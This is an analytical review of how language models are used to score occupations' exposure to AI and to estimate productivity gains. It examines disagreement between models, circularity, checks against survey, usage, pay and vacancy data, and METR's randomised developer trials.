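5. Therefore a higher score from a newer model may reflect a change in AI's reach or a change in the instrument, and researchers cannot update the 2023 scores just by running the old rubric on a new model.

The first premise is true of the GPT-4 ratings, though GPT-4 was rating tools built on its predecessors. It is not true of the headline figures of 80 and 19 per cent if they rest on the human ratings, as the authors' stated preference suggests. The comparison of models supports the second premise well, because the rubric and tasks stayed the same. Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* (2026) reports the researchers' suggestion that because financial analysts use AI heavily, later models may learn to associate the job with AI and rate it as more exposed. That would be strongly circular, but differences between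 four models don't show that it happened.

The third premise is plainly true. The fourth holds as long as researchers look only at the ratings, but measuring real work could make it false.

The conclusion follows from the second, third and fourth premises alone. If language models rated how much forklifts could speed up each task, and newer models gave higher ratings than older ones, economists could not tell whether forklifts had improved or the raters had changed. A change in the rater is enough to cause this problem, even when the model is rating a technology other than itself.

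Disagreement between models therefore shows that the ratings are unreliable, but not that they are circular. The ratings could also be circular even if the models agreed perfectly, since all the models might be repeating the same public beliefs about AI. To detect circularity, researchers would need to vary what the models rate as well as which model does the rating. They could have each model estimate the time savings from its own developer's system, a rival's system and an ordinary spreadsheet, then time workers using all three. Larger or more flattering errors for the AI systems than for the spreadsheet would be evidence of circularity, and larger errors for a model's own family than for the rival's system would be evidence of self-preference.

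The existing results do not suggest that models simply inflate the impact of their own developer's products. The rubric names OpenAI's products, but Anthropic's Claude gave the highest average rating, and Google's Gemini gave the lowest of the three new averages.

### Or did the models answer different questions?

Another explanation is that the models interpreted "exposure" differently. Yin accepts this possibility in the IZA article, noting that the word could mean that AI can do part of a task, that productivity will rise or that jobs will disappear. In a likely example from the Financial Times, Claude gives high scores to jobs from chief executive to factory supervisor, implying that AI tools can manage and supervise people, while Gemini gives the same jobs very low scores.

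In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues found that human raters and GPT-4 both tended to have trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where using AI would require several people to change their habits, and decisions and counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgement. The rubric doesn't specify whether AI "could" halve the time a task takes if the law or the staff would not allow it, so raters can follow the instructions and still disagree about whether to count such obstacles.

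Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, report that the disagreements in Yin's study were largest for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. Results were more stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work. This pattern would be expected if the rubric were the problem, because the rubric leaves the most room for interpretation in mixed jobs.

More specific questions seem to produce more agreement. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked how feasible it would be to train AI to do each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives automatic feedback. Their eight-part rubric covers questions such as whether software can check the result and whether a computer can simulate the setting. Three recent models' scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97, and their averages ranged from 29 to 33 out of 100. In *The Pulse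 Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, fourteen models rated exposure using a different rubric, and the reliability of a single model was 0.81.

These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the studies changed the models as well as the rubric. The 0.97 is also partly due to easy cases. In the main model's ratings, 44 per cent of tasks automatically scored zero because they require a body, and any two competent raters will agree about most of those. Henseke and colleagues likewise found that their models agreed much better on how British jobs rank by exposure than on the level of exposure.

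If interpretation is the main cause of the disagreement, a narrower rubric can reduce it but won't fix the scores already in use. In 2023, GPT-4 also applied some interpretation of the rubric that nobody had chosen. As *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out, GPT-4 produced its labels without being told to reason or given evidence about workplaces, so the labels come with no explanation of why they should still hold as AI improves.

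The Financial Times considers a more favourable explanation, that newer models give higher scores because AI has improved and they have learned about it. This may be true of GPT-5 and Claude, but it can't fully explain the differences between models, because Gemini 2.5 is also much newer than GPT-4 and its scores averaged only about 0.14. GPT-4's ratings also match measured use of AI most closely, although use may still rise to match the newer models' higher scores.

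Yin and her co-authors recommend that every study using such scores report results from several models. This would reveal findings that depend on one model, but not errors that all the models share. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) goes further and recommends that scores rest on outside evidence that readers can inspect, and that researchers revalidate the scores periodically because AI keeps changing.

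### Where the 2023 scores went

Lund and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, traced how the 2023 scores spread through later studies by universities, companies and governments. They argue that these studies often repeated the scores without the original paper's caveats. The scores describe what a language model of early 2023 could feasibly do, on tasks from American jobs, for work that divides neatly into pieces. Policymakers now want to know which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, but they cannot determine either from the scores alone.

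Using the scores outside the United States adds further error. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used them to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbots in Danish firms, and could include only occupations that matched clearly across the American and international classifications. A British analysis of employment, wages and hours used the scores as one of four measures, which required assuming that American and British job categories were equivalent. O\*NET also has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label training examples for AI companies.

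The Danish and British examples are research, not policy. Yin writes in the IZA World of Labor article that international organisations and governments rely on AI exposure estimates to forecast disruption and design retraining, but she does not name a decision that the 2023 scores changed. According to NerdWallet's *Is AI Really Coming After Your Job?*, a report from Senator Bernie Sanders also used a ChatGPT-based model to identify jobs AI could take over, and counted nearly 100 million.

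Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* advises policymakers to treat exposure scores as conjecture, partly because some scores are based on the assumption that a chatbot can accurately assess its own capabilities. Researchers could avoid that assumption by using the 2023 human ratings, but some use GPT-4's instead. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models and leaves the human ratings out of its comparisons.

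Newer measures that look independent of the 2023 ratings also use them. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) combines records of how people use Claude with those ratings of what a language model could theoretically do. A task counts as covered only if it is rated as theoretically feasible and has enough work-related use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* warns that such a hybrid score cannot serve as independent evidence of how widely workers have adopted AI. A match between the score and GPT-4's ratings would also be weak support for the ratings, because the ratings helped to produce the score.

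## Nine models rate British jobs: checking the scores against outside data

Henseke and colleagues compared nine models' ratings of British jobs' exposure to AI with workers' reports, records of Claude conversations, pay and job adverts. The comparisons support the models' ranking of jobs, but they give much weaker support to any figure for how many jobs are exposed. None of them can show whether all nine models share a mistaken belief about AI.

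### From 44 activities to a score for each worker

The tasks come from the British Skills and Employment Surveys. In 2023–24, 5,784 workers rated how important each of up to 44 activities was to their job, on a scale from "essential" to "not at all important". The raters were three of Google's Gemini models, five of OpenAI's GPT models, and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each model read a description of an occupation group and divided 100 per cent among the categories of the 2023 American rubric. The original rubric required a time saving of a half, but this version required only a quarter.

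Suppose a model rates the activity of writing long documents for a clerk's occupation group. It assigns a 60 per cent chance that a chatbot alone saves enough time, 20 per cent that this would take extra software or image tools, and 20 per cent that neither would work. The chance for extra tools counts half, so the activity scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.7. The model scores selling at 0.3. If the clerk rates writing long documents as essential (a weight of 1), gives selling a weight of 0.5 and gives no weight to any other activity, the job scores (1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5, or 0.57.

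Two clerks with the same job title can therefore get different scores, which is an advantage over measures that give a whole occupation one number. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 2.7 million tasks from British Civil Service vacancies. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in exposure, while profession and grade together accounted for only 4 per cent.

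The 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours, and the score in effect assumes that the rest of the job is similar. Henseke and colleagues tested this assumption against workers' reports of using AI. A randomly chosen AI user had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-user 72 per cent of the time. That fell to 66 per cent when they treated all the remaining hours as unexposed, and to 52 per cent, close to chance, when they treated them all as exposed.

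### Why the order is steadier than the level

The nine models' rankings of the 1,100 pairs of activity and occupation group had correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the average job scored 0.29 with one model and 0.46 with another, and the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent.

The share varies so much because many jobs score close to the 0.5 cut-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.105. If they followed a bell curve, 17 per cent of jobs would score above 0.5. Adding 0.06 to every score, to match the model with the highest average, would raise that share to 35 per cent, while subtracting 0.11, to match the lowest, would cut it to 2 per cent. Neither change would alter the order of the jobs.

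Changing the scores doesn't change the ranking as long as higher scores stay higher. Henseke and colleagues therefore converted every score to a percentile before using it. Percentiles are enough to test whether pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, even without knowing which model has the right level, but they aren't enough to estimate how many people need retraining.

The rubric affects the level of the scores in the same way. Raising the required time saving from 25 to 50 per cent cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29 to 4 per cent, but the two rankings of workers still correlated at 0.91. The level also depends on how much credit the rubric gives to software that nobody has built yet, as it did with the 2023 American ratings.

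Published figures still often depend on the level of the scores. Ledingham and colleagues multiply salaries by exposure and value the technically exposed work in the Civil Service at £7.5 billion, about 36 per cent of a £21.1 billion salary bill. They say this is not a forecast of savings. If average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 between models, as it did in the nine-model study, the same calculation would give between £6.1 billion and £9.7 billion.

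The ranking also has limits. Two jobs ten percentile points apart may have almost the same score. Ranks also varied between models. Media professionals ranked from 1st to 15th out of 78 occupations, although basic construction jobs were always in the bottom seven. Running the same model again changed the ranking little, with a reliability of 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Reliability between versions of Gemini was 0.75, about the same as between models from different companies. Updating an index with the newest version of the same model could therefore reorder the jobs as much as switching to another company's model.

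### Do workers in exposed jobs report using AI?

The survey asked workers whether they used software with artificial intelligence. Henseke and colleagues found that, within the same broad occupational class, workers 50 percentile points higher in the exposure ranking were 22.6 percentage points more likely to say yes. Across the models, the difference ranged from 18.6 to 25.0 percentage points.

The survey also asked about three other technologies. The ranking did not predict the use of automated machinery, as one would hope, but it predicted the use of information-sharing technology (0.239) slightly better than the use of AI. After the researchers allowed for each worker's use of the other three technologies, the figure for AI fell to 0.149. About a third of the original association therefore seems to reflect working with digital tools of any kind.

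Public talk about AI could have produced the association by shaping both the models' ratings and what workers call "AI". If so, the association should be weaker for questions that do not mention AI. It was no weaker for information-sharing technology. This is mildly reassuring, but the questions concern different technologies, so comparing the answers can't isolate the effect of the word "AI".

The researchers then added nine existing exposure measures to see whether the new ranking still predicted anything. Five measures built for older technologies lowered the marginal effect only slightly, from 0.226 to 0.220. Three generative-AI measures based on human judgements lowered it to 0.160, and GPT-4's 2023 ratings lowered it to 0.154. About two-thirds of the association remained after all nine were included.

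The models' ratings may not explain that remainder. The nine existing measures give everyone in an occupation the same score, whereas the British index also uses each worker's account of their own tasks. Someone who says that writing long documents is essential to their job gets a higher score and is probably more likely to use AI, even if the models' ratings are no better than the old ones. Having people rate the same 44 activities, and weighting their ratings the same way, would distinguish between the two explanations.

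### Do the models agree with people?

The British ranking correlates at 0.758 with the human ratings from the 2023 American study and at 0.753 with GPT-4's. If language models shared some peculiar way of interpreting task descriptions, the nine models should match GPT-4 better than they match people, but the two correlations are nearly equal.

This check would catch errors that only language models make, but not those that people share, such as an exaggerated idea of what AI can do with legal documents. It is also weaker because the American researchers had adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its answers closer to the human labels, so the two benchmarks will tend to have similar correlations with any other measure.

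As a further check, Henseke and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the tasks in a different survey, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. The resulting scores correlated at 0.94 with the British ones across 32 combinations of occupation and industry, so the ranking evidently does not depend on how the British survey words its questions. But language models rated the tasks both times, so any error they share in rating office work would affect both sets of scores.

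### What people ask Claude to do

Records of how people use AI don't depend on what workers choose to call AI. Anthropic has sorted Claude conversations into 630 groups, such as drafting professional emails, and published each group's share of all conversations. Henseke and colleagues matched these groups to the 44 activities and checked whether the activities that the models rated as more exposed accounted for a larger share of conversations.

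Within an occupation group, an activity 50 percentile points higher in exposure ranked about 26 percentile points higher in traffic (a coefficient of 0.511). The coefficient was significant for all nine models, ranging from 0.469 to 0.564. The analysis has 1,100 rows, but the traffic figures differ only between the 44 activities, so the evidence is weaker than the number of rows suggests.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did the matching, and three of the raters were also Gemini models. The researchers therefore repeated the matching with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developer had no model on the panel, and found an association of 0.577. With a simpler program that only measures text similarity, the association was 0.388. The association does not depend on Gemini's matching, though its size depends on the method.

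Claude traffic shows where people try AI, but not whether it saves them a quarter of their time, and it covers only one company's customers. The traffic data also did not separate work that a chatbot can speed up alone from work that needs extra software. When the researchers used only the ratings for a chatbot without extra software, the coefficient was about the same, at 0.468.

### Do newer models copy what people already do?

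To test whether the later models had picked up their ratings from accounts of how people already use AI, Henseke and colleagues compared six pairs of older and newer models from the same company. They held the older model's rating of an activity fixed and checked whether more Claude traffic for that activity predicted a higher rating from the newer model. It clearly did in one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When two activities had the same rating from the older model but one was 50 percentile points higher in traffic, the newer model rated that one about 8 points higher on average (a coefficient of 0.170). A similar test using workers' own reports of AI use found no clear relationship in any pair.

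The one positive result could mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro has learned what people use AI for, but it could also mean that the model understands the work better, and that the work it understands better is the work people bring to AI. The test also cannot detect any belief that was already in the oldest models. The American exposure study came out in 2023, before any of the nine models, so they could all have learned from it.

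Newer models did not generally give higher scores. Average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29 across the three Gemini versions. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46, then fell back to 0.35. If an exposure index rises after a change of model, that is therefore poor evidence that AI's reach has grown.

### Pay and job adverts under nine raters

Data on pay and vacancies do not depend on what workers call AI. Henseke and colleagues tracked the pay of 279,709 employees from 2017 to early 2026, and the number of new online job adverts by occupation and district. They ran each analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings. The table compares occupations 50 percentile points apart in exposure. It shows how pay and job adverts changed in the more exposed occupations, relative to the less exposed ones, from 2022 to the period after ChatGPT's release.

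| Model supplying the ratings | Hourly pay | New job adverts, allowing for remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.0% | +9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.1% | −1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.0% | +11.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | −2.0% | +14.5% |
| GPT-4o | −2.3% | −0.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.9% | +14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1% | +9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.8% | +18.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2.2% | +15.4% |

The choice of model hardly affects the pay estimates, all nine of which are negative and statistically significant. But the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had been narrowing since 2017, and it did not narrow faster when ChatGPT appeared. It held steady in 2023 and shrank again from 2024. That timing might fit the gradual spread of AI, but the earlier trend might equally have resumed.

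For job adverts, the result depends on which model is used. Scores from seven models show a clear increase, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o show small decreases that could be due to chance. A researcher could have published a precise positive result using only GPT-5.5, or reported no association using only GPT-4o.

To combine the nine estimates, the researchers borrowed a formula that statisticians use for missing data:

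combined variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/9) × variance between the nine estimates

For pay, the nine estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points and the typical sampling error is 0.7, so disagreement between the models makes up about 5 per cent of the combined variance. For adverts, the standard deviation is about 7 points and the sampling error about 1, so disagreement makes up 98 per cent. Collecting more adverts would therefore barely narrow the margin of error on the combined estimate, which is positive but indistinguishable from zero. The formula makes no assumptions about models outside the panel, so its margin of error applies only to these nine.

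Remote work explains the difference between the two cases. Before the researchers allowed for it, the scores from all nine models showed that adverts had fallen by about 13 per cent in more exposed occupations. But exposure and the share of people working from home correlate at 0.82 across occupations, so about two-thirds of the variation in exposure (0.82 squared) is associated with remote work. Allowing for remote work leaves the other third, where differences between the models' scores matter much more.

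Agreement among the nine models therefore did not rule out a misleading result. They agreed on the fall in adverts because they all give high scores to jobs that people can do from home, and demand for those jobs may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. The same caution applies to Ledingham and colleagues, who found about 10 per cent fewer Civil Service postings for each standard deviation of exposure in the second year after ChatGPT's release, but do not claim that AI caused the drop.

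### Why a shared error stays hidden

An error that every model makes cannot be told apart from the truth using ratings alone, so Henseke and colleagues say that their panel cannot show whether such an error exists or how big it is. Outside data could reveal a shared error, but only if the data's own errors were unrelated to the models' and it measured the right quantity. Workers' reports might reflect the same public discussion of AI as the ratings. Claude traffic measures only use, and the newer models may have learned from accounts of that use. Pay and job adverts depend on many things besides AI, and a mistaken belief about AI could itself reduce hiring.

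The ratings are estimates of time saved, but none of these sources measures time. Timing workers with and without AI on a random sample of the 1,100 pairs would be enough to estimate the models' average error.

### Checks that are only partly independent

Some sources that look like outside evidence contain the ratings they are supposed to test. For example, Anthropic's measure of Claude use excludes every task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023, no matter how often people use Claude for it.

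*Who Counts as Exposed?* shows how much this filter inflates GPT-4's score. In a test set of 3,391 tasks, 257 had recorded use. GPT-4's ratings put a used task above an unused one 77 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. But the filter had already set recorded use to zero for 1,528 tasks because GPT-4 had rated them as unexposed. A rating that only repeated the filter, and did no better than chance on the remaining 1,863 tasks, would score 74 per cent. On those 1,863 tasks, GPT-4's ratings scored 54 per cent, while averages of seven newer models' ratings scored 64 to 67 per cent.

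The British comparison with Claude traffic avoids this trap, because it uses shares of conversations that nobody had filtered by exposure.

Measures can also overlap because they use the same source data. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* finds a correlation of 0.83 between GPT-4's scores and the older abilities index. Both draw on O\*NET, so a mistake in its description of a job can affect both.

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* has a different overlap, because the model selected to rate tasks from Chinese job adverts had helped to set the consensus it was tested against. The paper had fourteen models score 100 items and compared each model with the consensus of all fourteen. The selected model had the second-lowest average error, 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper acknowledges that this test measures closeness to the other models and not to human judgement.

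Removing the chosen model from the consensus would change little. If the consensus is a simple average, the model's error would rise from 0.064 to about 0.069, because its distance from the consensus is 13/14 of its distance from the average of the other thirteen judges. The more serious weakness is that those judges are also language models, so a model that shares their mistakes would do well on the test.

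Scores adjusted to match one company's usage data can reflect the habits of that company's customers. *Who Counts as Exposed?* weighted seven models' ratings so that the combined score matched Claude use as closely as possible. Since about 92 per cent of tasks had no recorded use, the calculation favoured whichever model gave the lowest ratings, and Qwen3 received half the total weight. With these weights, the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 39.0 million to 30.1 million. The ratio of average exposure among the best-paid fifth of workers to that among the worst-paid fifth rose from 3.9 to 4.9. A retraining programme based on the adjusted scores would therefore favour better-paid workers more, partly because they resemble the people who use Claude.

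The adjustment also let the models' ratings affect how much the evidence against those ratings counted. If a task had no recorded use but the models rated it as exposed, the calculation gave that zero less weight, because people might be using another product or might not have started yet. The paper calls this a deliberate circularity. Giving every zero full weight would have lowered the count further, to 26.2 million.

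### Giving the models evidence to read

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, from May 2026, proposes that a model read evidence before it rates a task. For each of 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, a search program looks for relevant passages in over 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. The model receives these passages and survey data about the occupation, such as how much of the work happens face to face, and must explain its rating.

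This made the ratings more repeatable. Changing the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers altered more than 20 per cent of the labels without the evidence, and under 1.6 per cent with it. Readers can also see which articles a model relied on, but neither advantage shows that the new labels are more accurate.

To test that, the authors took tasks that a model had labeled differently with and without the evidence, and asked judges which label was better. Two of the judges were language models. Prometheus, a small model built for judging, preferred the evidence-based label in a large majority of cases. GPT-5.4 Mini also tended to prefer it, but more often rated both labels plausible. Both models could read the explanations given for the labels, so they may have favored the label whose explanation cited sources.

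The five human judges were all authors or members of their research group. For each of 200 tasks, they saw only the two labels, in random order. Their majority vote favoured the evidence-based label in 70.1 per cent of cases and the other in 24.3 per cent, although the abstract says the evidence-based label won over 72 per cent. Agreement among the judges was moderate, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hiding the source of each label was a sensible precaution, but the evidence tended to lower the ratings, so judges who already believed that unaided models exaggerate AI's reach might prefer the lower label even without knowing its source.

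The paper also reports that the evidence raised the scores' correlation with Claude use by 3.5 to 9.2 per cent and brought the scores down towards the level of that use. The filter in Anthropic's data complicates the first result. Anything that lowered the scores would have produced the second, since people do not yet use Claude for everything it could speed up.

The same three researchers ran a larger test for *Who Counts as Exposed?* in November 2026, with results less favourable to their proposal. With seven models, the added material lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31 but did not improve the ranking of tasks. The chance of ranking a task with recorded Claude use above one without it went from 81 to 80 per cent, and the models became slightly worse at separating physical from non-physical work. However, the correlation between the scores for whole occupations and Claude use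 rose from 0.60 to 0.66. The models received the articles, the survey data and more detailed instructions together, so nobody can tell which of them caused these changes.

So the evidence mainly changes the level of the exposure scores, which is the hardest part to check. Some of the lower scores look doubtful. The ratings made with evidence classify as unexposed 12 per cent of the tasks for which people demonstrably use Claude, or 24 per cent after the adjustment to Claude use. These ratings are not necessarily wrong, because people may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes.

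News articles are also an odd way to correct a model that repeats public beliefs about AI, because the model learned those beliefs partly from news articles. The paper acknowledges that reporting can be promotional and covers office work far better than physical work. A low score for a roofer may therefore mean only that journalists have not written about AI and roofing. In one published example, the search for a neuropsychologist's counselling work returned articles about careers advice. The model rightly ignored them, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training and the survey data.

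The November paper also reports a test in which three large language models and four people, three of them from outside the project, chose between its labels and those based on the 2023 scores. Its authors don't treat the results as evidence, because they had picked tasks on which their own labels had a visible advantage and because the model judges might share the raters' beliefs. They recommend a new comparison on randomly chosen disputed tasks, with labels from people who have worked in the occupations concerned.

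## Claude estimates how much time Claude saves

An exposure rating is a guess about time savings on work that nobody has observed. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, instead used tasks that people had brought to Claude. Nobody had timed those tasks either, so Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read each conversation and estimate how much time Claude had saved.

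### Two estimates for each conversation

The sample was 100,000 Claude.ai conversations from free and paying users. Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do what the assistant had done, assuming the professional already had the right knowledge, background information and tools. In response to a separate prompt, it estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including typing, reading, thinking and any directly relevant work outside the chat.

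Suppose Claude estimates that a report would take a professional 90 minutes and that the user spent 18. The saving is 1 − 18/90, or 80 per cent. Those figures are close to the study's averages of 1.4 hours of unaided work and a saving of about 80 per cent. Savings ranged from 20 per cent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 per cent for compiling information from reports. In the most extreme cases, Claude estimated that users had finished 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes.

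Errors in Claude's two estimates cancel out only if both are off by the same factor. If the professional would have needed 45 minutes for the report, the saving is 60 per cent. If the user also spent 9 minutes fixing the report after closing the chat, the saving falls to 40 per cent.

### From tasks to the American economy

Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET, the same American database that the exposure ratings use, and took the median estimates for each task. Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their week between tasks. It estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23 per cent of their time writing and maintaining code. The researchers took each occupation's share of total pay from official wage data, and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample.

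The simplest way to total the savings is to multiply each one by its task's share of labour costs and add the results. If a task makes up 2 per cent of labour costs and Claude estimates that AI cuts its time by 80 per cent, the estimated saving is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 per cent, of all labour. If AI actually cuts the time by 40 per cent, the saving is 0.8 per cent.

Anthropic's method uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, and takes the logarithm of the speed-up instead. Work done in 80 per cent less time is five times as fast, so the same task adds 0.02 × ln 5, or 3.2 per cent. The figure is higher because this method assumes that people keep spending the same share of labour costs on the task and get five times as much of it done. The method is also more sensitive to exaggerated time savings. If the true saving is 40 per cent, the gain is 1.0 per cent, so an estimate of 80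 per cent roughly triples the gain.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reconstructed the national figure in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). It calculates that people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11 per cent of American pay. The total gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or nearly 18 per cent. Spread over ten years, that gives Anthropic's headline figure of 1.8 per cent a year, which would double the rate at which American labour productivity has grown since 2019. The table shows how this result would change if the average saving were smaller.

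| Average time saving | Labour freed by a task with 2% of costs | Gain from that task by Anthropic's method | National gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 56% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 14% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The lower rows are realistic possibilities. Anthropic cites randomised trials that found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and some that found none, though many tested older models. The headline figure also assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI does not improve in that time. Anthropic therefore presents it as an exercise and not a prediction.

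Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* reports that Anthropic has since lowered the figure from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year to allow for how reliably Claude completes tasks. *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of the company's fourth Economic Index report, explains that Claude speeds up complex tasks more but succeeds at them less often. The adjustment corrects for failures, but it does not test whether Claude estimated the time correctly when it succeeded.

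### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript doesn't show what the user does afterward. A lawyer may spend an hour checking citations, or give up on the answer and start again in a new chat. Claude's prompt included an instruction to allow for relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude could only guess how much there was. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates miss this extra work and probably overstate the savings to some degree.

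A transcript also doesn't show whether the user would have done the task without AI. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick. Its example is a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five. Without AI, the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change a day. When AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the same split produces 4 documents and 4 code changes.

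The engineer's old workload would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, a productivity gain of 67 per cent. The new workload would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200 per cent. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, that value has risen by 124 per cent. Someone who read the AI transcripts alone would see only code changes, each finished five times as fast, and might report a gain of 400 per cent.

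Anthropic avoids part of this problem because its weights come from O\*NET's list of ordinary work, not from what people ask Claude to do. METR still thinks the national figure is probably too high, because each O\*NET task covers many pieces of work. An office worker may give Claude the memos that only summarise a document and write the delicate ones alone. Anthropic's method applies the speed-up from the summary memos to both kinds.

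### How good are Claude's guesses?

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI were consistent. It reworded the prompt and ran each version on 1,800 conversations. The estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, which is evidence that they are consistent but doesn't show whether they are accurate.

The more useful test used 1,000 software tickets (short descriptions of bugs or requested features) from open-source projects. Developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and then recorded the actual time. Anthropic compared Claude's estimates and the developers' estimates with the recorded times.

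| Who estimated | Correlation of ranks | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse than the developers at estimating how long tasks take. That is a fair description of how well the estimates rank the tasks by length, but on the log scale the developers' estimates account for about 45 per cent of the variation in recorded times and Claude's for about 21 per cent. Claude was at a disadvantage because it saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

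The direction of the errors matters more for measuring savings. Claude overestimated how long short tasks take, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. A correlation cannot detect this bias, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. But doubling the estimate of unaided time would make a true saving of 60 per cent look like 80 per cent.

The tickets also test only one of Claude's three sets of estimates, and only for software. Nobody checked Claude's estimates of the time users spent, or of how workers divide their week. Anthropic could check the time spent by asking a random sample of users to keep a record. The time they would have needed without Claude is harder to check, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without Claude. To check it, researchers need to choose at random who works without AI.

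### Developers who felt faster and were slower

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

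Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 80.

The slowdown is out of date, because coding tools are much better now. The gap of about 40 percentage points between measured and perceived speed still matters, because most later figures depend on asking people how much faster they are. If users had agreed with Claude that it saved them 80 per cent of their time, their agreement would have been weak support for Claude's estimate.

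Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, though both intervals include zero. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

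METR thinks these figures are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. A participant's account, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back tasks that seemed too daunting to do without AI.

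METR concluded that the design no longer worked, and its list of research up to late August 2026 contains no newer productivity trial. A model's estimates of time saved will become harder to check as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it so that researchers can measure how long they take.

Surveys are much cheaper. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the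 gain.

### Estimates from coding agents' transcripts

METR (2026) also tried Anthropic's approach, in an exploratory analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o condensed the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results. METR told GPT-5 to count no time for failed work, abandoned work or setting up agents.

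This improves on Anthropic's method in two ways. Claude was not assessing its own usefulness, and the time people spent was measured from a record of their activity. METR counted every ten-minute window in which someone typed at least one message, and counted it once even if that person was running several agents. It found that staff finished their Claude Code tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as without AI, depending on the person.

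METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. When staff estimated the unaided time for 34 of the transcripts, GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, and usually higher. The correlation on a log scale was 0.83, which METR notes is higher than the 0.46 Anthropic reported for Claude. But the two are not comparable, because Anthropic used recorded times and METR used its staff's estimates.

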